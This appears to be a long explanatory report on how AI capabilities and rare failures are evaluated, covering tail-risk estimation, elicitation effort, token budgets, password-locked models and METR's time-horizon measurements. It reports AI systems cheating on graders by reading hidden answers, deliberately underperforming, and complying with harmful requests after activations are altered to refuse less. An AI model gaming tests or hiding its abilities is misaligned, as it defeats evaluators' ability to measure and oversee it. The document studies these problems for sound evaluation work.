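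*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling is unreliable for the rarest events because it often finds no trigger and returns an estimate of exactly zero, while the recombination method tends to estimate too high. The paper's own method works in stages, each time keeping the activations that come closest to producing the token and generating variations on them. If a tenth are kept at each stage, six stages reach a probability of one in a million. This method was more accurate than recombination on two of the three small models and about equal on the third. But when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, recombination could score better because it tends to overestimate, so an evaluator worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it.

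*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied full answers from larger models, using 313 harmful requests and five open models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 samples. To estimate such probabilities more efficiently, the researchers altered each model's activations so that it refused less often, sampled answers from the altered version, and weighted them by how likely the original model was to give them. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly, which removes much of the computation needed to measure elicitation probabilities for Jones and colleagues' method. It requires access to the model's weights and a second model to judge which answers are harmful.

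Outsiders can test a closed model in stages too, if they have a graded measure of how bad each answer is. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), with as few as 200 runs. They studied excessively long answers, which waste computing power. They generated prompts by converting random numbers into strings of tokens, so their probabilities help compare models but, as they say, do not estimate how often users would meet the problem.

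These methods have so far dealt mostly with single answers, whereas a break-in like the one at Hugging Face takes an agent many steps. Angell and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

### When the assumptions fail

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution, but small differences in wording can greatly change the results. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase their harmful requests, one request's probability of success rose from about one in a million to 19%. They also accurately forecast the worst case among unseen paraphrases, but they had divided the paraphrases at random, so both halves probably contained versions of the same requests and resembled each other more closely than most real tests resemble future use.

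OpenAI tries to predict a new model's behaviour by testing it on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) describes taking conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details and having the new model write the next reply. The technology site AlgeriaTech reports that the estimated rates of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and by a factor of about ten in the worst cases. The method cannot reliably detect behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000, so predicting a one-in-a-million behaviour still requires extrapolation.

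The straight-line forecast also requires a sample that reaches the tail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates three sources of error. Chance variation in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature can make it too high or too low, and it is too low if scores climb faster than the line. The forecast is also too low if the sample lacks a rare but dangerous kind of query. In one of the paper's experiments, 0.32% of prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has about a 13% chance of containing at least one, compared with 94% for a set of 891. If the test contains none, the scores of the other prompts may not indicate how well the attacks work, and then fitting a different curve cannot correct the forecast.

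They built that example to make the method fail, but the method also failed on real messages. They used a sample of user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability, in a larger set of such prompts, that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the larger set had only eight times as many prompts as the sample.

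Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its tail fits the line. In their main experiments, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. The training needs safeguards, such as a rule against raising risk scores. Without that rule, the forecast improved, but the highest probability that the model would leak a secret password rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

The forecast can also fail when users adapt, because it treats queries as independent draws. In the example with 1,000 test queries, the line implies that about one query in 5.4 million works more than half the time, so 100 million uses would include fewer than 20 such queries. If somebody posts one of them online and copies then make up one in every thousand queries, the same number of uses would include 100,000. Jones and colleagues did not test this, and they suggest repeating the forecast on live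 queries after release. That could reveal a new kind of attack as it spreads, but only after some people have used it.

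## How much does the result depend on the evaluator's effort?

A forecast of rare behaviour, like any other test result, describes a model in one set-up. The same model may do much more with a better prompt, more tools, a longer run or some extra training. If an evaluator stops elicitation too early, the score she reports will be too low. If she gives the model too much help, she may supply part of the ability herself.

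### Prompts and tools

Rewriting the prompt takes little effort and can remove failures that have little to do with skill. METR's elicitation guidance (2024) gives examples of agents that act as if they can't use the internet when they can, describe a solution instead of carrying it out, or submit an unchecked answer with plenty of their token budget left. An extra sentence or two of instruction may fix these failures. A model's performance can also depend on details that an evaluator would not think to vary. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

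A prompt can also help too much. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if some "reasonable" prompt elicits it, meaning a prompt that does not itself provide the capability. To test translation from French, an evaluator may ask the model to act as a professional translator, but she may not paste in a French dictionary. In the flaw-finding test, she could fairly remind the model that programs often use the size stated in a file without checking it, but she could not name the faulty line, because finding it is the hard part of the task.

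Tools and scaffolds take more work to build, and their effect varies greatly from task to task. *Proof of Time* (2026) tests how well models judge scientific ideas, using a fixed collection of background material that does not contain the answers. On its questions about university faculty, accuracy rose from near zero without tools to about two-thirds with them. Most models also improved when the limit on the number of messages an agent could exchange rose from 15 to 50. Claude models gained the most and GPT models levelled off earlier, so the gap between two models depended partly on the limit.

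A score with tools measures the model and its tools together. That is useful for predicting what an attacker with a web browser could do, but it is weak evidence of what the model knows. A scaffold can also contain its builder's expertise. A scaffold that listed the 32 steps in The Last Ones, for example, would remove much of the planning that the test is supposed to measure.

### Longer runs

Evaluators can also let each run continue for longer. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested six models on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, and added existing results from two cyber evaluations with limits of 50 and 100 million. On those five benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but a separate model ended the run if three or more answers in a row were equivalent. In half of the runs, the tested model was told whether each answer was right.

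AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks (roughly six) in AISI's suite of short cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. When the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance increased by about 25% on two software benchmarks and by about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, although the academic questions had a limit of 5 million.

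The gains look different when measured from the budget that other evaluators normally use. The table gives the average gain across models, measured from the largest budget where published budgets vary.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
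| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software benchmarks show almost no gain here because the published evaluations with larger token budgets already allow most of the tokens that help. An evaluator working at the low end of the published range, below 1 million tokens on both benchmarks, would miss the 25% increase. AISI's percentages are probably relative increases, since the FrontierMath score rose only 11.7 points over the same tenfold range. That gain is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems.

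Longer runs can also raise scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers raised scores by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when it was not. Nobody can give that feedback on a question that has never been answered, but attackers often get it by seeing whether a break-in worked.

Even in the runs without feedback, scores are slightly inflated because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

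### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

If an agent needs 500,000 tokens for each hour a skilled person would take, a budget of 2.5 million tokens covers tasks of up to five hours. On a ten-hour task, the run stops halfway, and the grader records the same failure as for a model that could not start the task. A one-hour task needs only a fifth of the budget, so the agent has tokens left to correct mistakes or start over.

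The limit therefore affects strong models more than weak ones. An old model that cannot get beyond one-hour tasks is unaffected, while a new one that could finish ten-hour tasks appears able to finish only five-hour ones. If evaluators keep the same budget for years, progress will seem to slow down even when it has not.

To check that longer tasks need more tokens, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, by any agent, on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The number of tokens rose with human working time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. At a power of 1, an hour-long task needs 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, and at 0.7 it needs about 18 times as many. AISI's rule of thumb rises more steeply, from thousands of tokens for a minute of work to millions for an hour and billions for a week. AISI has not yet published the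 full analysis, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend. It is still plausible that longer tasks need more tokens, and this fits the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones, which no model completed with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The token budget has a large effect on the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. On its short cyber tasks, AISI estimates that the best models' horizon at 80% success is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI's curve implies that this twentyfold increase in budget would have lengthened the horizon at least twentyfold if tokens were the only obstacle. It grew only sevenfold, so something else must also limit the models on long tasks. The 14-hour figure is rough because the suite has few tasks of that length.

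Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. With the smaller budget, AISI had earlier estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the trend over that whole period were also 60% steeper at the larger budget, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months. A government that planned its safeguards around the 4.7-month estimate could fall well behind the models' abilities, although both figures come from a narrow set of hacking exercises and may not apply to other work.

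### Where more tokens do not help

On HealthBench, where a model can't test its medical advice on a patient, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit.

But the models hardly used the larger HealthBench budget. McFadyen and colleagues report that every run without feedback, and 99.5% of runs with it, ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. The plateau therefore shows that the models ran out of new answers in this set-up. The models may have lacked medical knowledge, but McFadyen and colleagues also mention that the scaffold may have been unsuitable or the grader unable to detect further improvement.

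Within computer security, the effect of a larger budget also depends on the kind of task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) took finished runs from attacking and defending agents and calculated what each would have scored with a smaller budget. Agents solved more of the attack exercises in Cybench as spending rose. On a set of defensive investigations, extra spending didn't meaningfully improve scores, and the best score came from one of the cheaper runs. An evaluator who tested only defensive work could wrongly conclude that budget doesn't affect results.

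Truncating finished runs saves compute when drawing the whole curve, because one long run gives a result for every smaller budget. But it may underestimate performance at those smaller budgets. An agent told it has 50 million tokens may spend the first 5 million exploring, whereas it might start work at once if told it had only 5 million.

Budgets from different studies are also hard to compare, because researchers count tokens differently. An agent rereads much of its record at every step, and developers charge less for this repeated text, which they keep in a cache. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) counts cached tokens in full towards its budget of 100 million. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) has a budget of 5 million, in which a cached token counts for a tenth of a new input token and an output token counts for two. Suppose a run uses 9 million cached tokens, 800,000 new input tokens and 200,000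 output tokens. The first method gives 10 million, and the second gives 2.1 million if a new input token counts as one. *When Agents Slow Down* argues that the choice shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape. A reader with a single score instead of a curve can't correct for such a shift.

Published results often omit the budget. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources for these benchmarks, including papers, system cards and leaderboards. They found no token limit in 42 of them and no limit on the number of answers per run in 28.

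### More runs, and someone to choose between them

An evaluator can also split her tokens across several runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that had the same total budget, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded (pass@10). Splitting the budget raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, where they counted any answer above the median score as a success, it raised the rate from 50% to 78%, although longer runs had barely helped.

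When a token budget is split across ten runs, each run may have too little to make progress on work that requires many connected steps. Ten runs began to do better than one run with the same total budget at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but only at 9 or 10 million on FrontierMath. Even there, the success rate rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

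Success in at least one of ten runs is useful only if somebody can tell which run succeeded. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), a study of ten models, uses the term "verification gap" for this problem, in which an agent may produce the right answer in one of its attempts but fail to choose it.

Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time, and a user collects ten independent answers. There is a 97% chance that at least one is right. If she can't tell right answers from wrong ones and picks one at random, she will be right 30% of the time, the same as if she had asked once. Suppose instead that she has enough expertise to accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and she uses the first answer she accepts. She will then be right about 66% of the time. Collecting a hundred answers would barely improve this, because nearly all her remaining errors come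 from accepting wrong answers.

This is why the same pass@10 can mean different things for different dangers. A hacker with ten exploits can try them all and see which works, but the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had no similarly quick way to check a genetic sequence. Models can do some of the checking. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had a model choose among the submitted answers, and on some benchmarks its choices made up much of the difference between the answer the agent would otherwise have given and the best one.

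### Do benchmarks miss 82% of performance?

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for the value of many answers. According to its subtitle, benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. The researchers ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question, and asked how well someone could do by always choosing the best result. Many of the researchers work at Martian, a company that develops ways of choosing between models.

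The first estimate assumes a perfect router, which sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. The best single model on each benchmark had an average accuracy of 82.4%, and the perfect router reached an estimated 88.8%. The router's figure includes a correction for luck because, with only ten runs per model, the model that looks best on a question has often just been lucky, and choosing it every time would exaggerate the gain.

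The 82% comes from a second calculation, in which a perfect judge sees all 210 answers to a question and picks a correct one if there is any. Average accuracy then reaches 95.2%, so benchmarks would miss about 13 points of accuracy. The 82% is a reduction in errors, though the average error rate falls by 73%, from 17.6% to 4.8%. Fowler and colleagues get 82% by calculating the reduction on each of the sixteen benchmarks separately and averaging the results. A coding test on which the best model already scored 97.4% therefore counts as a 100% reduction in errors, because the judge finds a correct answer to the last few questions.

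The assumption that the judge is perfect and requires no effort matters more than the arithmetic. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four possible answers each, the judge reaches 100%. But if 21 people who knew no science each guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time. The judge would pick that person's answer, so all the knowledge in the result could come from the judge.

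Producing the answers also costs money. The abstract describes the comparison as matched on cost, but for the 82% figure the average cost rises from $0.17 to $9.34, a factor of about 55. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that real judges make mistakes and cost money, and expect that a more efficient procedure could stop at the first correct answer. They also say their frontier is not itself a way to deploy models.

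This result is most relevant where a program can do the judging. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, success rises from 41% to 74% if only one of the 210 runs has to pass, while the average cost rises from $2.61 to $123. A criminal who could test his results automatically might find that worth paying. However, he would be using 21 models, so the figure reflects what the whole market offers and doesn't measure how dangerous any one developer's model is.

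### Further training, tested on abilities that are known to exist

Evaluators can train the model further on the task, which is called fine-tuning. This requires access to the model's weights or to a training service, so outside evaluators often can't do it. The results are also hard to interpret, because a model that improves may have learned a new ability rather than shown one it already had, and a lack of improvement may only mean that the training method was too weak.

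Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the methods on models whose true ability they knew. They trained small open models, most with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to perform far below that ability by default. Then they tried to restore the original performance without using what they knew about how it was hidden. The tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

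Supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. This method trains the model to imitate worked examples, which here mostly came from the much stronger GPT-4. On the tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information. Performance ended close to the known maximum on every task except explaining errors in code, where a large gap remained.

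One example cannot teach a model to program, so in these cases the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Training on examples of one kind of mathematics problem also restored performance on the others, and training on programming improved performance in mathematics. An evaluator may therefore not need demonstrations of the most dangerous task itself. But the models had learned to hold back on both subjects, and examples from a subject on which they had never held back did little to help.

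Poor demonstrations gave much weaker results. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and less capable model, the trained models outperformed Llama but often stayed far below their true ability, however many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem will arise whenever a model is better at a task than anyone who could write the demonstrations.

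An evaluator who can't demonstrate a task can still use reinforcement learning if she can recognise success. In one version, called expert iteration, researchers had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors. It worked less well in mathematics, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows, and the model produced few correct solutions to learn from.

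These results may be too optimistic for other models. The hidden abilities were recent and prominent products of training, while a real model might have one that it almost never uses. In a separate experiment with tiny networks, Greenblatt and colleagues built in the underperformance from the start of training instead of adding it at the end, and recovery then took two to four times as many examples. The experiments date from 2024, used models far weaker than today's, and did not test abilities that depend on tools. They support using fine-tuning when good demonstrations exist, but a failed attempt is not strong evidence that a model has no abilities hidden by deliberate underperformance or some other cause.

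### Deciding when to stop

An evaluator could always try one more prompt or double the budget again. METR proposes a stopping rule based on the reasons why runs fail. It asks evaluators to divide their tasks into a development set, on which they may improve the agent as much as they like, and a test set that they keep for the end. They then read the failed runs and sort the failures into three kinds:

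- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as a refusal, a crashed tool or a prompt that cuts off half the instructions.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea.
- Trade-offs have a fix that could cause trouble elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but if it checks less it may make mistakes on other tasks.

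Work on the development set ends when the evaluators have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If fixing the five most important causes only reveals new ones, they may stop. For any spurious failure that remains on the test set, they either repair it and run the task again or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. The evaluators may also repair trade-offs if they decided to do so before the test.

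Suppose the agent in the flaw-finding test fails ten development tasks because it never opens the manual for its debugging tool, and six because it loses track of how memory is laid out. The evaluator would add a note about the manual and try again. She would also make a serious attempt to fix the memory problem, perhaps with a better tool, and accept the failures if that didn't work.

METR adds several warning signs that elicitation has gone wrong. A model that fails easy tasks probably needs more elicitation. If an agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, its builders may have fitted it too closely to the development tasks. If a score falls after evaluators exclude or repeat runs, somebody may be gaming it. An outside reviewer can read the records and check whether the evaluators classified each failure correctly.

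Sorting the failures takes judgement, and mistakes can raise or lower the score. METR acknowledges that the procedure will overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat real failures as spurious. In 2024, it also described the guidelines as informed guesses, because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as expected.

The rule covers the agent's mistakes but does not by itself settle how long each run should be. METR's example protocol (METR (2024)) gives each test task its own token budget, which at least allows more for long tasks. McFadyen and colleagues offer a way to check whether a budget was large enough, by measuring how fast the score is still rising at the end:

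rate = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

The rate of improvement is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. A rate below 1 counts as a plateau, so the last doubling of the budget must have added less than 0.3 points. On AISI's 71 cyber tasks, with five runs each, one extra success adds 0.28 points, so two extra successes during that doubling are enough for a curve to count as still rising. One model's result is therefore weak evidence, but all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the budget was probably too small. AISI is now working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks.

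A plateau shows only that more tokens have stopped helping in that set-up, and a better tool might improve results further. Evaluators can allow for this with a safety margin. To estimate how large the margin should be, METR (2024) measured in a companion study how much OpenAI's later training and modest extra effort had improved agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those agents are too old for the figures to apply to current models, but evaluators could repeat the study with each generation.

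At the end of an evaluation, METR wants the evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and do not expect another team to beat their score by much. METR accepts that another team trying a hundred strategies might still find one that brings a large improvement within a week. It recommends testing the declaration by having a second team try to improve the model, which would show how much the first team had missed.

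How much effort is enough also depends on whom the evaluator is worried about. If she wants to know what a teenager with a cheap subscription could do, a few good prompts and a small budget may be realistic. For a government with its own engineers, even 100 million tokens per run could be too few. Either answer can go out of date even if the model stays the same, because falling token prices let the teenager afford runs that only a government would have paid for before.

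## Why can time-horizon tests no longer place the strongest models?

An evaluator can't tell how good a model is if it passes nearly every task she has, even with thorough elicitation. METR ran into this problem in 2026 with its best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

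### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or computer security, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

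Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 self-contained tasks that a program can grade. METR first adjusts the scaffold on a small, separate set, then runs the model six times on each test task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR checks that the token budget was large enough, because too small a budget lowers the measured horizon.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve can be written as

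P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here, s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, because P is one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P is 80%.

Suppose a test has seventeen one-hour tasks, ten four-hour tasks and two sixteen-hour tasks, and a model attempts each once. It solves 16 of the one-hour tasks (94%), 8 of the four-hour tasks (80%) and 1 of the sixteen-hour tasks (50%). A curve with h = 16 hours and s = 1 passes exactly through all three points, so the model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

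A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### A few long tasks decide the result

In the invented test, the model solved one of the two longest tasks. The table shows what the best-fitting curve would give if the model had solved neither or both, with all other results unchanged.

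| Sixteen-hour tasks solved | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| One | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| Both | More than 1,000 hours | 20 hours |

If the model solves both, the data don't show where its success rate falls to 50%. The curve is nearly flat by then, and the horizon is where it would cross 50% if it kept the same shape for another thousand hours. If the model had solved all 29 tasks, the fitted curve would never fall to 50%. The 80% horizon changes less because there are more results near it.

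METR's suite is much larger than this, but it too has few very long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but has measured human times for only five of them. The previous suite had 14 such tasks, with measured times for six, so METR added long tasks faster than it timed people on them.

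Errors in the human times matter because METR treats each time as exact. In the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty included and found that the confidence intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since the people who failed would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. METR expects an error in the other direction, because its testers lack the background knowledge of people who do such work every day and so probably take longer.

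A systematic error in the human times would have a larger effect. If all the times were wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, so the growth rate stays the same. The trend would be distorted if that factor grew with task length, which could happen if METR had used better people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

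METR's formula also assumes that a tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount anywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this against the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain some of the fast growth in horizons while models were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range. Fithian's more flexible curve also predicted results better than METR's, but no curve can make up for the lack of tasks at the top of the scale.

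Changing the set of tasks can also change the estimates. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the human baseline and the task family, rather than as constants of the model.

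### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. The curve of success rate against task length is therefore shallow where it crosses 50%, so raising the whole curve by five percentage points would move the 50% horizon to about 21 hours.

On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values in a statistical fit. Such a penalty usually favours flatter curves. When a model passes most of the tasks in a suite, a flatter curve tends to reach 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty can lengthen the horizon. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by roughly 17%, to about 12 hours.

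The confidence interval was much wider than that correction, running from 5 to 66 hours according to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR had measured a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, and at that rate the horizon would take about eleven months to grow from 5 hours to 66. Opus 4.6 appeared to have doubled the horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, in two months, but Lee points out that nobody could tell whether this was real acceleration or a statistical artefact.

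Opus 4.6 was hard to place because it had solved some of the suite's most difficult tasks. METR needs some tasks that a model passes and some that it fails, and it was running out of the second kind. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded suite "nearly saturated".

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it gave the horizon only as "at least 16 hours" and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The result supports the claim that Mythos Preview could do longer tasks than earlier models, but it gives no upper limit. The same result would fit a model that fails most 20-hour tasks or one that completes 200-hour tasks.

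### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

A second difficulty, cheating, arose in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its written reasoning before release. According to R&D World, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. A model cheats when it gets the grader to accept a run by using a method the task does not allow, such as reading a hidden answer instead of working it out.

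METR normally counts such runs as failures. METR (2026) also calculated what happens under two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

In the invented test, for example, if the model had cheated on both sixteen-hour tasks, counting them as failures would give a time horizon of 7 hours, and counting them as successes would give more than 1,000 hours. Discarding them would give 16 hours, but that would be an extrapolation, because the longest remaining task takes four hours.

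Each rule also has a flaw in principle. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting it as a success can overstate that ability, because getting past the grader by cheating is not evidence that the model could do the work. Discarding cheating runs removed all of Sol's data on several of the most informative long tasks, and it could also bias the remaining data if models tend to cheat when honest work is going badly.

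METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when a person is barefoot and more than 3,000 when she puts on boots. METR still judged, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, that Sol was not far above the best existing models. That may well be right, but the judgment relies on the same trend that the measurement was meant to check.

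One remedy is to change or remove tasks that are easy to cheat on, as METR did when it revised its suite in January. But a stronger model may find new ways to cheat, and reviewers can count only the cheating they detect.

### Off the scale

A test is saturated when the strongest models pass it so often that their scores no longer distinguish them. A thermometer that only goes up to 50 degrees has the same problem in an oven. It shows that the oven is hotter than 50 degrees, but it gives the same reading at 150 as at 250.

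Saturation is easy to see on an ordinary benchmark because scores bunch up near 100%. A time horizon has no maximum, so the fitted curve can give estimates longer than the tasks can test. A reader who saw only "270 hours" could not tell that almost no task in the suite was longer than 16 hours. The warning signs are a very wide interval around the estimate and a horizon near or above the length of the longest tasks.

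AISI's cyber tasks were near the same limit in May 2026. AISI estimated that the best models' 80% time horizon with a large token budget was longer than nearly all the tasks in its suite, and Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's simulated networks.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted route for the attacker, so a model had to find its own. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

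Zero Energy therefore clearly separates Sol from the two later models, but gives little indication of how far apart they are. A model only slightly better than GPT-6 Astra and one that could break into much better defended networks would both score twelve out of twelve. Evaluators can still compare speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra took longer and cost more. These differences matter to an attacker with a limited budget, but they don't show what either model would do against a harder target. AISI presented the results as a minimum and said the models' abilities probably exceeded them.

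### A longer suite

METR published a new measurement on 20 November 2026. The full title of the post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays a report that the update includes much longer tasks than the original suite, and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

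The new tasks extend the scale well past 16 hours, so METR can again estimate time horizons for models that the old suite could not place. But the lengths of the added tasks are estimates, so the exact figure of a week is less certain than the conclusion that horizons are still growing fast.

The extra room may not last long either. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, and the longest tasks in a suite would have to grow as fast. Timing three people on a 16-hour task takes 48 hours of skilled work, while a 160-hour task would take 480 hours, or twelve working weeks, and some of them may give up before the end. As its tasks get longer, METR will probably have to rely even more on estimated completion times.

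The results were different on open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A program can't grade the first task, and developers find it harder to train models on work where nobody can check success quickly. A horizon based on checkable tasks may therefore overstate what models can do in work that depends on judgement.

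### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Critics of the time horizon had made this objection before METR's update. Lee notes that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the work was good. Tests that a program can grade leave most of this out.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses records from inside two developers and finds that AI agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons he extrapolates from Epoch AI's index of general ability are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His 16-minute figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

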